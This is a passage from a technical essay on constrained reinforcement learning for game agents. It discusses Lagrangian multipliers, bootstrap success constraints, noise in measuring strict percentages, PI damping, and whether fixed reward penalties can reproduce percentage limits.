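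The size of each update also depends on the optimiser. Roy and colleagues use Adam, which scales each step according to the size of recent gradients. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) notes, for a similar method, that Adam's first step equals the learning rate in size, however large the violation. A lava share of 2% and one of 40% would therefore lead to the same first step. Later steps depend on the history of gaps, so the arithmetic above is a better guide to the direction of the updates than to their size.

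The agent observes its violation rates so far in the episode, although the combined reward doesn't require this, because a step in lava reduces the reward by the same amount whatever happened earlier. Roy and colleagues do not report an experiment without these rates, so the effect of including them is unknown.

### Keeping the multipliers bounded

If an agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a constraint, the multiplier keeps rising in the meantime. A very large multiplier leads to very large changes in the policy, which can destabilise training. Roy and colleagues prevent this by passing the multipliers through a softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

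$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k.$$

Training now adjusts the parameters $z_k$. The weight $\lambda_0$ goes to the main reward, and $a_0$ is a reference value for it.

A constraint can still dominate the reward, because the ratio of its weight to the reward's is $e^{z_k - a_0}$, which has no upper limit. With one constraint and $a_0 = 0$, setting $z_k = 3$ gives the cost a weight of 0.95 and the reward 0.05, a ratio of about 20. Setting $z_k = 6$ raises the ratio to about 400, but raises the cost's weight only to 0.998.

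*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) had already divided the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ for the same reason. With a single constraint, the two formulas give the same weights if $\lambda = e^{z - a_0}$. The softmax extends this to several constraints, and each update changes the ratio between weights by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. At the arena's learning rate of 0.03, a typical Adam step changes the ratio by about 3%, so doubling it takes about 23 updates, or 46,000 environment steps.

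The formula could keep the agent from using its 1% allowance for lava. Roy and colleagues do not let the parameters $z_k$ fall below zero, so the ratio cannot fall below $e^{-a_0}$. If $a_0$ is 0, the penalty for each step in lava is always at least as large as a reward of 1, even when the agent is well within its limit. A penalty of only 0.053 made the short cut unattractive in the earlier example, so the agent would avoid lava altogether. A larger $a_0$ would weaken this effect, but Roy and colleagues do not list the value they used.

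To test the normalisation, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then a feasible one for another 2.5 million. Without normalisation, the multiplier grew throughout the first phase, the critics' errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. With normalisation, the multipliers and the errors remained bounded. The critics do not use the multipliers, so their errors probably diverged because the policy was changing too sharply for their estimates to keep up.

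The test, which is deliberately extreme, shows that normalised training can withstand a long period in which the agent cannot comply. A benefit is also plausible for the arena's ordinary requirements, but Roy and colleagues report no comparison with unnormalised multipliers on those.

### The bootstrap constraint

Normalisation makes the weights add up to 1, so the reward's weight shrinks as the constraints' weights grow. With many constraints, the reward may have almost no influence on what the agent learns while it is still looking for a feasible policy.

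With all five behavioural constraints in the arena, the agent learned to meet the limits by standing still in most episodes. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) give two further reasons for this on the project's web page. The first is that some constraints work against each other. For example, an agent that is learning to jump less is slow to discover that jumping is a good way to cross lava. The second is that neural networks tend to forget earlier behaviour as they learn something new, so the agent kept shifting from one constraint to another and never stayed within all the limits long enough to make progress towards the goal.

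An agent that stands still is also hard to improve through small changes. If it starts to walk, it will probably step in lava or exceed the speed limit before it learns to reach the goal, and the penalties will make it go back to standing still.

Roy and colleagues address this by making the task itself a constraint. They add an indicator for success and require the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of that rate, the multiplier for this constraint rises just as the one for lava does, so the task can carry enough weight against the behavioural limits.

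Success alone is a sparse signal, and the main reward gives more guidance because of its shaping term. Roy and colleagues therefore lend the success multiplier to the main reward, whose weight becomes

$$\tilde{\lambda}_0 = \max(\lambda_0, \lambda_{\text{success}}).$$

They call this a bootstrap constraint. Suppose $a_0$ is 0, the five behavioural parameters are all 2, and the success parameter has risen to 4. The softmax gives the reward a weight of 0.01, each behavioural constraint 0.08 and success 0.59. The bootstrap constraint raises the reward's weight to 0.59. Once the agent reaches the goal often enough, the success multiplier falls. When the behavioural multipliers have fallen too, $\lambda_0$ is again larger than the success multiplier, and training goes back to maximising the reward in the usual way.

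The success threshold gives the designer some control over priorities. Roy and colleagues explain that a demanding threshold puts the task first, whereas a lenient one mainly gets the agent moving before the other constraints dominate. They contrast this with an earlier method by Calian and colleagues (2020), which effectively relaxes constraints that the agent fails to meet for some time. The bootstrap constraint keeps all the behavioural thresholds in force, but adds a requirement that may be impossible to meet alongside them. For example, if every route to the goal in 5% of arenas crossed a wide lava field, it might be impossible for any policy to satisfy both the lava limit and the 99% success requirement.

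### Results in the arena and in OpenWorld

In the arena, Roy and colleagues paused training every 20,000 steps and tested the agent for ten episodes. They ran each experiment five times, each with a different random seed. They then tried the method in OpenWorld, whose buildings, tunnels and mountains make navigation much harder.

| Requirements | Training steps | Seeds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
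| Arena, none | 10 million | 5 | Quickly learned the task but broke all five limits |
| Arena, one limit at a time | 3 million | 5 for each limit | Met the limit and generally solved the task |
| Arena, all five limits | 10 million | 5 | Met the limits but failed at the task |
| Arena, five limits and a success constraint | 10 million | 5 | Met the limits and solved the task |
| Arena, five limits and the bootstrap constraint | 10 million | 5 | Same as above, but learned the task much faster |
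| OpenWorld, four limits and the bootstrap constraint | Up to 50 million | Not stated | Met the limits and solved the task |

In the single-constraint runs, the agent could meet each limit alongside the task. An agent that had to avoid excessive jumping still learned to navigate quickly, but the lava limit made the task considerably harder. The unconstrained agent walked into lava, ran out of energy, jumped incessantly and moved at full speed, so none of the five limits was trivial.

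The runs with all five limits are the best evidence for the bootstrap constraint, since they add one component at a time and keep the training length the same. The agent failed the task without the success constraint and solved it with the constraint added. Also using that constraint's multiplier to weight the reward made learning faster. However, all these runs used normalised multipliers, which Roy and colleagues name as one reason the reward had too little influence. They report no run with five limits and unnormalised multipliers, so part of the bootstrap constraint's benefit may come from offsetting the effects of normalisation.

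They also replaced soft actor-critic with TD3, another common algorithm, and again trained five agents on the full set of requirements. These agents performed well and satisfied all the constraints, so the method does not seem to depend on a particular learning algorithm.

The published curves are averaged over the five seeds. An average below the limit doesn't guarantee that every agent complied, which matters because a designer usually wants one agent to put in the game. Ten test episodes per seed are also few for judging whether an agent reaches its goal 99% of the time.

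In OpenWorld, the agent had limits on lava, energy, time off the ground and time not looking at the marker, but no speed limit. The success threshold was 80% instead of 99%, so an agent could fail one attempt in five and still comply. The experiment shows that the method can work on a larger problem, but its reliability is hard to judge because the number of seeds is not reported.

In their blog article, Roy and colleagues write that the agent succeeded in OpenWorld without "any modification to the Lagrangian wrapper hyperparameters". The settings in the paper's appendix tell a different story:

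| Multiplier setting | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps between updates | 2,000 | 1 |
| Initial value of $z_k$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only the initial value is the same. The learning rate is 600 times lower in OpenWorld, but the updates come 2,000 times as often. If each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, the parameters can move by 0.1 over 2,000 steps in OpenWorld, compared with 0.03 in the arena. OpenWorld uses frequent updates on a large batch, the combination that caused overshoot in the preliminary experiments, but the much lower learning rate presumably compensates.

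The difference matters because the method is meant to spare designers from tuning. It removes the search for penalty weights, but someone still had to choose multiplier settings for each environment. Roy and colleagues do not say how many attempts this took in OpenWorld, where a single run lasts up to 50 million steps.

### Strict percentages are hard to measure during training

The multipliers respond to a measured share, which is only an estimate of the true one. In a batch of 2,000 steps, a 1% limit allows 20 steps in lava. If an agent has a true share $p$ and its lava steps are independent of each other, the standard error of the measured share, or its typical error, is

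$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{2000}} \approx 0.0022.$$

This is 22% of the limit. An agent that meets the limit exactly will often have between 16 and 24 lava steps in a batch, so the multiplier rises or falls even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

Compliance with OpenWorld's 0.1% lava limit is harder to measure, despite the larger batch. The limit allows five lava steps in 5,000, and the standard error is about 0.045 percentage points, or 45% of the limit. The 10% marker limit allows 200 violations in 2,000 steps, with a standard error of less than 7% of the limit, so compliance is much easier to measure.

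Lava steps tend to cluster, however, which makes the estimate less precise. If each visit lasts five steps, the 20 permitted steps in the arena amount to four visits, and the standard error rises to about half the limit. In OpenWorld, the five permitted steps would be a single visit, so more than a third of batches would contain no lava steps even if the agent were exactly at its limit.

The goal requirement is noisy too, because each episode provides only one success or failure. If episodes last 50 steps, a batch of 2,000 steps contains 40 episodes. At a true success rate of 99%, about two thirds of batches have no failures, giving a measured rate of 100%, and a single failure lowers it to 97.5%.

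Larger batches reduce the error, but stricter limits require more steps. A designer would need about 10,000 independent steps to bring the standard error down to a tenth of a 1% limit, and about 100,000 for a 0.1% limit. A batch that long would include steps from many outdated versions of the policy.

A lower learning rate also helps, because the multiplier adds up many measurements and their errors partly cancel. Averaging over 25 separate batches reduces the error to a fifth of that in one batch. However, a lower learning rate also slows the response to real violations. Updating more often does not help if the batches overlap. In OpenWorld, each new batch shares 4,999 of its 5,000 steps with the previous one, so one visit to lava affects about 5,000 successive updates.

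### Damping the multiplier

Even with perfect measurements, the multiplier tends to overshoot. It rises as long as the agent exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the agent starts to comply. The agent then avoids lava more than necessary. The multiplier falls while the share is below the limit, and by the time the share climbs back to 1%, the penalty is too weak to stop it from rising further. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or a slow recovery from an overshoot, in most of the *Safety Gym* environments they tried.

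They compared the multiplier to a controller, such as a thermostat. The standard update is integral control, in which the setting depends on the sum of all past errors. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which depends on the current error. The resulting PI controller sets the multiplier to

$$\lambda = \max\left(0, \; K_I \sum \text{gaps} + K_P \times \text{latest gap}\right),$$

where $K_I$ plays the role of the learning rate and $K_P$ sets the strength of the damping. Keeping the learning rate of 5 from the earlier example and adding a $K_P$ of 10 changes the multiplier as follows:

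| Measured share in lava | Standard multiplier | Multiplier with PI control |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 |
| 0.5% | 0.275 | 0.275 − 0.05 = 0.225 |

The standard multiplier is still rising when the share has halved to 2%. With PI control, the multiplier is highest when the violation is worst and falls as the agent improves, which makes an overshoot less likely. Stooke and colleagues also tested a derivative term, which raises the multiplier when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit.

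In a task where a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation at four cost limits. It also reduced total violation during training over a wide range of learning rates across four environments, with four runs per setting. A high learning rate alone could also suppress the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

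Other results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the controlled and standard multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), the controlled version earned an average return of 6.4 on a task where a simple robot moves between goals, against 21.8 for the standard one. It did better on a running task, with 2,798 against 1,841. The choice of gains may explain much of this variation. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the multiplier oscillates if the proportional gain is too large and responds slowly if it is too small.

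Noise is a particular problem for strict percentages because the proportional term passes each measurement error straight to the multiplier. With a $K_P$ of 10 and lava visits of five steps, the measurement error in one arena batch would typically shift the multiplier by about 0.05. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the measurements for the proportional and derivative terms, which reduces the noise but delays the response.

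The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, instead achieves damping by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. The effective weight on lava is then the multiplier plus a constant times the current gap, as long as that weight is positive. This closely resembles PI control. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proved that the two methods produce identical updates for constraints that require an exact value. For upper limits such as those in the arena, they converge to the same solutions. The proof extends the older method's guarantees to PI control and shows that too much damping can make the optimisation problem badly conditioned, which slows learning.

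The equivalence assumes one policy update for each multiplier update. The arena's schedule has about ten, so a designer could not rely on the guarantees when adding PI control there. In that case, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian. Roy and colleagues used neither form of damping.

Two methods from 2026 try to improve the correction further. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates how much everything except the multiplier is changing the cost, and compensates for it. In the arena, for example, the agent might enter lava more often because it has learned to walk faster. The standard and PID updates are special cases of this controller. So far, the evidence for it comes only from simulations.

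Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, takes into account how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. While the agent exceeds the limit, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda + \alpha \, \frac{\text{violation}}{\lVert \text{gradient of the cost} \rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If a small change in the policy would greatly reduce the time in lava, the gradient is large and the extra correction is small, which helps to prevent an overshoot. If the cost barely responds, the correction is stronger. It vanishes once the agent complies, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

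Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks, using five seeds. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the cost limit, though sometimes by a small margin, such as 23.8 against 23.1. On one running task, another method's return was over 40% higher while staying within the limit. The researchers tested only one constraint per task and leave experiments with several to future work. They also warn that the gradient estimate may be noisy when costs are sparse, as they are with a 1% limit on lava.

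Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these methods depend crucially on the multiplier, but that there is only limited evidence on how well updating it automatically works.

### When a multiplier never stops growing

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien observe that a multiplier that keeps growing often means no policy can meet the constraint. With a fixed penalty, the training run doesn't show whether an agent that still breaks the limit needs a larger penalty or has been given an impossible constraint.

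*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies the same reasoning to individual situations in automated driving. It learns a separate multiplier for each state. A multiplier of zero means the state is safe, a nonzero finite multiplier means it is on the boundary of safety, and an infinite multiplier means the constraint cannot be met from that state. In practice, the method treats any value above a set number as infinite.

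Softmax normalisation can hide the warning. If two constraints conflict and both parameters $z_k$ keep rising together, their weights level off at about 0.5 each while the reward's weight shrinks towards zero. A designer who looks only at the normalised weights might think that training has settled, but the growth is still visible in the parameters.

Growth can also occur because the agent has not yet discovered a behaviour that would satisfy the constraint, such as jumping over lava. A designer can investigate by training the agent with that constraint alone, as Roy and colleagues did for each of their five constraints. If the agent can then meet the limit, the constraint is feasible by itself, and the problem is either a conflict with the other constraints or the difficulty of learning them together. Loosening one threshold at a time may help identify which constraints conflict.

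Rapid growth early in training is less informative. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum of past gaps rises quickly when the limit is tight and the untrained agent is far from meeting it. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives older gaps progressively less weight. This prevents runaway growth, but the multiplier then stays above zero only if the agent keeps exceeding the limit. With the gains from the PI example, holding the multiplier at 0.30 would require a constant gap of 0.30/(5 + 10) = 0.02, so the agent would settle at 3% of its time in lava instead of the 1% the designer asked for.

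## When a fixed penalty can reproduce a percentage and when it cannot

If the multipliers settle during training, a designer could in principle copy their final values into the reward as fixed penalties and train a new agent without constraints. Whether the new agent would meet the percentages depends on the shape of the trade-off between reward and cost.

### Some weight gives the right value

With its multipliers held fixed, the Lagrangian objective is

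$$J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k J_{C_k}(\pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k d_k.$$

The last sum does not depend on the policy, so maximising this expression is the same as training on a penalised reward with weights $\lambda_k$. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the expression that any policy reaches. $D(\lambda)$ is at least the best return under the limits, because the expression is at least as large as the return for any policy that meets every limit. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest value of $D(\lambda)$ and the best return under the limits.

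Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero when the agent may use any policy, the reward is bounded, and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. Varying the weights therefore traces out the same best trade-offs as varying the limits. This is the theoretical case for penalties, since some set of weights gives exactly the right optimal value.

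Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps. A shortcut earns 10 and crosses four steps of lava, while a detour earns 8 and crosses none. A 1% limit allows an average of one lava step per episode, so the agent can take the shortcut in at most 25% of episodes. Doing so earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5, the best return under the limit. With a fixed penalty for each lava step, the results are:

| Penalty per lava step | Shortcut after penalties | Detour | Best behaviour | Time in lava | $D$ |
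|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.4 | 8 | Always the shortcut | 4% | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8 | Any mixture | 0% to 4% | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 8 | Always the detour | 0% | 8.6 |

The smallest value of $D$ is 8.5, at a penalty of 0.5, and it equals the best return under the limit.

The gap closes because the set of achievable visitation distributions is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It is convex because an agent can produce any blend of two policies' distributions by choosing between the policies at random at the start of each episode. Csaba Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that a single policy that randomises in each state can produce the same blend, so the agent does not need to remember which policy it chose.

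Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums over the visitation distribution, so the achievable pairs of lava share and return also form a convex set. In the example, the upper edge of this set is a straight line from 0% lava and a return of 8 to 4% lava and a return of 10. Each penalty weight sets the slope of a line, and training on the penalised reward finds the highest line with that slope that still touches the set. Because the set is convex, every point on its upper edge lies on such a line for some slope.

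The theorem holds only approximately for neural networks, which cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy, divided by $1-\gamma$. The theorem also concerns the best policy the network could represent, which training may not find.

The gap may also be nonzero for other kinds of requirement, such as a limit on the share of episodes that touch lava. Chen and colleagues warn that no fixed coefficient is guaranteed in general to give the constrained solution for such a limit, and they bound the gap instead of proving that it is zero. The theorem applies again if the state records whether the agent has already touched lava, because the problem is then an ordinary CMDP.

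*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for agents that must meet their limits under the worst of several possible environments. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the uncertainty about the environment is removed. The geometric argument no longer applies because each policy has its own worst-case environment, so expected costs are no longer weighted sums over one shared set of distributions.

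### The right weight can still give the wrong policy

At a penalty of 0.5, the shortcut and the detour are both worth 8 after penalties, and so is every mixture of them. Taking the shortcut 25% of the time is optimal, but so is taking it every time, which is four times the limit. Maximising the penalised reward therefore does not favour the compliant mixture.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states the general result that every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised reward at the optimal weights, but other policies may maximise it too. Szepesvári explains why there must be other such policies when only randomised policies solve the constrained problem. The penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy, which in this case does not solve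 the constrained problem.

He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Playing each option equally often is her only strategy that he cannot exploit. Similarly, every policy in the lava example scores the same as long as the penalty stays at 0.5, but if the penalty were an adjustable multiplier, it would stay there only under the 25% mixture.

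Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return. Choosing between its two actions with equal probability gives a third of the time in each place, which is optimal. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed bonus for each step in a region, no choice of bonuses forces this behaviour. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If either is above 1, it stays for ever in the region with the larger bonus. If both equal 1, every policy gives the same reward.

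They don't consider the example contrived and expect such ties to be widespread. However, the example depends on the shortcut being worth the same in every episode, and in the arena the goal and the lava move each time. Suppose the shortcut still crosses four lava steps, but its advantage over the detour is spread evenly between 0 and 4. At a penalty of 0.75 per lava step, the agent takes the shortcut only when the advantage exceeds 3, which happens in 25% of episodes. It meets the 1% limit exactly without randomising and earns 8.875 on average, more than the 8.5 it would earn by taking the shortcut in a random quarter of episodes.

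Here a fixed penalty works well, and small errors in its size have little effect. A penalty of 0.7 gives 1.2% of time in lava, and 0.8 gives 0.8%. The designer still has to find the right value, 0.75, which depends on how the advantage varies and cannot be calculated from the 1% requirement alone.

Some algorithms also break ties in a way that helps, such as soft actor-critic with its small reward for varied actions. If the choice of route were a single action and this reward had a strength of $\alpha$, the agent would take the shortcut with a probability $p$ given by

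$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{(2-4w)/\alpha},$$

where $w$ is the penalty per lava step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a penalty of about 0.527 gives exactly 25%. But the share of time in lava falls from 2% to 0.5% as the penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.55, so a suitable weight exists but is easy to miss.

### Oscillating multipliers and the final policy

An adjustable multiplier moves back and forth across the same tie. Suppose the multiplier rises by 0.02 for every lava step above the permitted one and falls by 0.02 for every step below it, and the agent always takes the best route for the current value. At 0.49 the agent takes the shortcut, which is three lava steps over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.55. The agent then takes the detour three times, and the multiplier falls to 0.53, 0.51 and back to 0.49.

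The agent takes the shortcut once in this cycle of four episodes. On average, it spends 1% of its time in lava, which meets the limit, and earns 8.5, the constrained optimum. But whenever the designer stops training, the current policy spends either 4% or 0% of its time in lava, so no single policy from the cycle solves the problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the multipliers keep changing and the agent always follows a policy that is optimal for their current values, its long-run behaviour meets every limit with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multipliers' step size. The theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit and that the measured rates are unbiased. It does not guarantee that the policy at any given moment is close to optimal.

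Real agents also take time to switch policies. In a simulation of the two-region task with 400,000 short episodes, the multiplier for one region passed the critical value of 1 after about 382,000 episodes. The policy changed about 8,000 episodes later, because the agent had to relearn what to do. Meanwhile, the multiplier kept growing, and the agent fell further short of the requirement before correcting itself.

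Szepesvári traces part of the problem to the relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the agent had to choose the less rewarding action at least half the time. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between the two actions. When the multiplier changed faster, the policy settled slowly at the right mixture after some oscillation. He notes that nearly all the learning papers that separate the two speeds update the multiplier more slowly. He has not seen a complete analysis of the faster-multiplier alternative, and his own test of it is very simple. Damping the multiplier, as in PI control, can also reduce the swings.

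A designer could also keep all the policies from the cycle and choose one at random for each episode. With one shortcut policy and three detour policies, this gives the correct 25%. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store the whole sequence when the policies are large neural networks. Averaging the networks' weights does not solve this, because the resulting network may not behave like an average of the policies.

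Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, likewise object that guarantees about averages let violations at one stage cancel out against caution at another. They instead penalise the square of the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. If $p$ is the probability of taking the shortcut and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the lava example becomes

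$$\max_p \; \left[ 8 + 2p - \beta \max(0,\, 4p - 1)^2 \right].$$

The maximum is at $p = 0.25 + 1/(16\beta)$. With $\beta = 10$, the agent takes the shortcut in 25.6% of episodes and spends 1.025% of its time in lava. A larger $\beta$ brings the time in lava closer to 1%.

A fixed coefficient can therefore come close to the right mixture, provided the penalty depends on the average rather than on each lava step separately. No reward for individual steps has this form, because the penalty for one step in lava depends on how often the policy enters lava overall. Training has to estimate that rate and keep recalculating the penalty. Wolf and colleagues prove that their final policy is close to optimal and nearly feasible, but their proof covers only finite environments and an agent that aims to explore as widely as possible, not to complete a task.

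### Adding the multiplier to the agent's state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the multiplier may never settle and let it keep changing after training. Their agent observes the current multipliers as part of its state. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of states and multipliers and teaches the agent the best behaviour for each, using the ordinary penalised reward. It does not update the multipliers until the trained agent acts, when they start at zero and change according to how often each behaviour has occurred.

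The multiplier then serves as a memory because, as long as it stays above zero, it is proportional to the accumulated difference between the agent's record and the requirement. In the lava example, a shortcut pushes the multiplier above 0.5, and the agent takes detours until it has made up for the excess. The agent can switch between the two without further learning, so it avoids the long delays seen in ordinary training.

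The method was tested on a square area with four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. But the agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test shows that the method can find compliant behaviour but not how much performance it preserves.

The game also has to detect lava steps and update the multipliers while people play. If the multiplier started at zero, the agent in the lava example would take the shortcut in its first nine episodes, before the multiplier passed 0.5. A designer could avoid this by starting from a value saved during testing. Once the multiplier passed 0.5, the agent would take the shortcut in every fourth episode. This meets a limit on the long-run share of time, but an observant player might notice the pattern.

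Yu and colleagues add a running total of the constraint to the state instead of using a multiplier. At each step, they adjust the agent's reward by the change in a function of this total. These changes cancel over time, as in potential-based shaping, except that the final value remains, so the agent is in effect penalised for its accumulated excess. Yu and colleagues contrast this with the method of Sootla and colleagues (2022), which imposes an infinite penalty once the agent has used up its budget. An infinite penalty suits a limit that the agent must never exceed, but Yu and colleagues need a bounded penalty for their proofs.

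### When the agent may not randomise

Designers may not want an agent that chooses at random. Szepesvári observes that randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation, for instance in autonomous driving. Without randomness, the fixed penalty would be adequate in the lava example, because the best deterministic policy under the 1% limit is to always take the detour, and any penalty above 0.5 produces that policy.

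This is partly luck. Suppose a third route crosses one lava step and earns 8.3. It is now the best deterministic choice under the limit, but no penalty $w$ selects it. It beats the detour only if 8.3 − $w$ is more than 8, so $w$ must be below 0.3. It beats the shortcut only if 8.3 − $w$ is more than 10 − 4$w$, so $w$ must be above about 0.57. On a plot of reward against lava steps, the route lies below the straight line between the other two, and maximising a weighted sum never selects such a point. Searching directly for deterministic solutions is also hard. Szepesvári shows that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

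Ramirez and colleagues use a similar failure to argue against fixed penalties in deep learning generally, in a position paper that they revised in 2026. Their example is to choose a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. The cosine falls and the sine rises as $x$ grows, so the solution is to increase $x$ until the sine reaches the limit. The penalised version is

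$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \; \left[ \cos x + c \sin x \right].$$

If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0, far below the limit. If $c$ equals 1, both endpoints are minima and every point between them is worse.

This failure is more serious than the tie between lava routes, where the right mixture was at least among the best policies. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$ and the corresponding multiplier is about 0.58. With that multiplier, the solution maximises the penalised expression over the range, although the aim is to minimise it. Gradient-based training with an adjustable multiplier still found the correct answer at every limit tested, but only with strong damping. Without damping, it oscillated or got stuck at one end of the range.

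The zero duality gap depends on the agent being able to mix policies, so the example does not contradict it. Choosing 0 half the time and $\pi/2$ the other half would give an average sine and cosine of 0.5 each, which is better than the cosine of 0.87 at $\pi/6$. The failure is therefore relevant to agents that must be deterministic and to networks too limited to represent the required mixture.

### A classifier with a 70% requirement

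Ramirez and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a weight when a suitable one probably exists. They trained a simple classifier to separate 400 points into two classes of equal size, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. Without the requirement, the average was about 50%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights (zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100), then used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier.

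None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 smallest, all 1 or less, gave between 50% and 54%. The next weight, 2.15, gave 75%, and larger ones pushed the average towards 100%. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target. The five that failed were zero, which never changes the multiplier, and four that were too small to reach the target in the available training time.

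The weight of 2.15 satisfied the requirement, since 75% is above the 70% minimum. But overshooting the target reduced accuracy to 74%, compared with 84% in the runs that reached 70%.

In nearly all the successful runs, the multiplier settled at 1.83, which lies between the grid weights of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search may well find a fixed weight that works, and 1.83 is an obvious candidate. The experiment shows that step sizes are easier to choose than weights, because a wide range of step sizes leads to the same multiplier, but it does not rule out a fixed weight that works.

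It was also supervised learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. The algorithm could calculate the average probability exactly at every update. A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its share of time in lava from a noisy sample, and its experience changes with its policy, so the range of suitable step sizes may be narrower.

A second experiment tested a more sensible search for the penalty weight, training a network to recognise handwritten digits using about half its connections. The researchers repeatedly halved the interval between a weight that was too low and one that was too high, and needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. They argue that a constrained method needs only one run, and they measured its extra computing time as less than 2% per run. A sevenfold difference is substantial, but far smaller than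 the one suggested by Roy and colleagues' blind search over 343 combinations. With several requirements, however, the weights interact, and halving an interval works less well.

### Accountability and the case against constraints

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a constraint makes it easier to hold developers to account. "At most 1% of steps in lava" is a true-or-false claim about the agent that other people can check. Raising the limit to 2% visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty from 0.6 to 0.4 may relax it just as much but looks like routine tuning. For example, a reader can see at once that Roy and colleagues lowered the success requirement from 99% in the arena to 80% in OpenWorld.

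The argument supports stating a limit and testing agents against it, but a team can do both without constrained training. It could publish the 1% requirement, train with penalties, and reject any agent that fails the test. Ramirez and colleagues accept that developers can measure the rate an agent reaches under fixed penalties. They argue that the penalised problem contains no stated limit to compare that rate with, so a team has to maintain the limit separately.

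One of the objections they list is that a penalty may describe the designer's wishes better, since many quantities are preferences with no natural threshold. They agree, and restrict their claim to non-negotiable requirements. This concession matters for game characters, because a designer who asks for a character to face a marker 90% of the time would probably accept 88% in exchange for much better navigation. The percentage in such a requirement is mainly a convenient way to say roughly what the designer wants.

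Penalties are also simple and often work well enough after moderate tuning. Ramirez and colleagues reply that multiplier methods can keep most of the same training software, and that an acceptable compromise is not the same as meeting a strict requirement. The second reply is convincing only when the requirement really is strict. For other requirements, a designer who already has suitable weights gains little by switching to multipliers.

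A more technical objection is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Training may oscillate or diverge, and damping adds more settings to tune. The paper answers that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that it moves the difficulty into choosing the penalty weight. This is only partly right, because fixed penalties avoid the oscillation that a changing multiplier causes. The paper later calls for constrained methods that need less tuning, and says that current ones often fall short.

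A model that meets its requirement on the training data may break it on new data, so meeting a constraint during training cannot replace testing the finished agent. Penalties do nothing to prevent this problem either.

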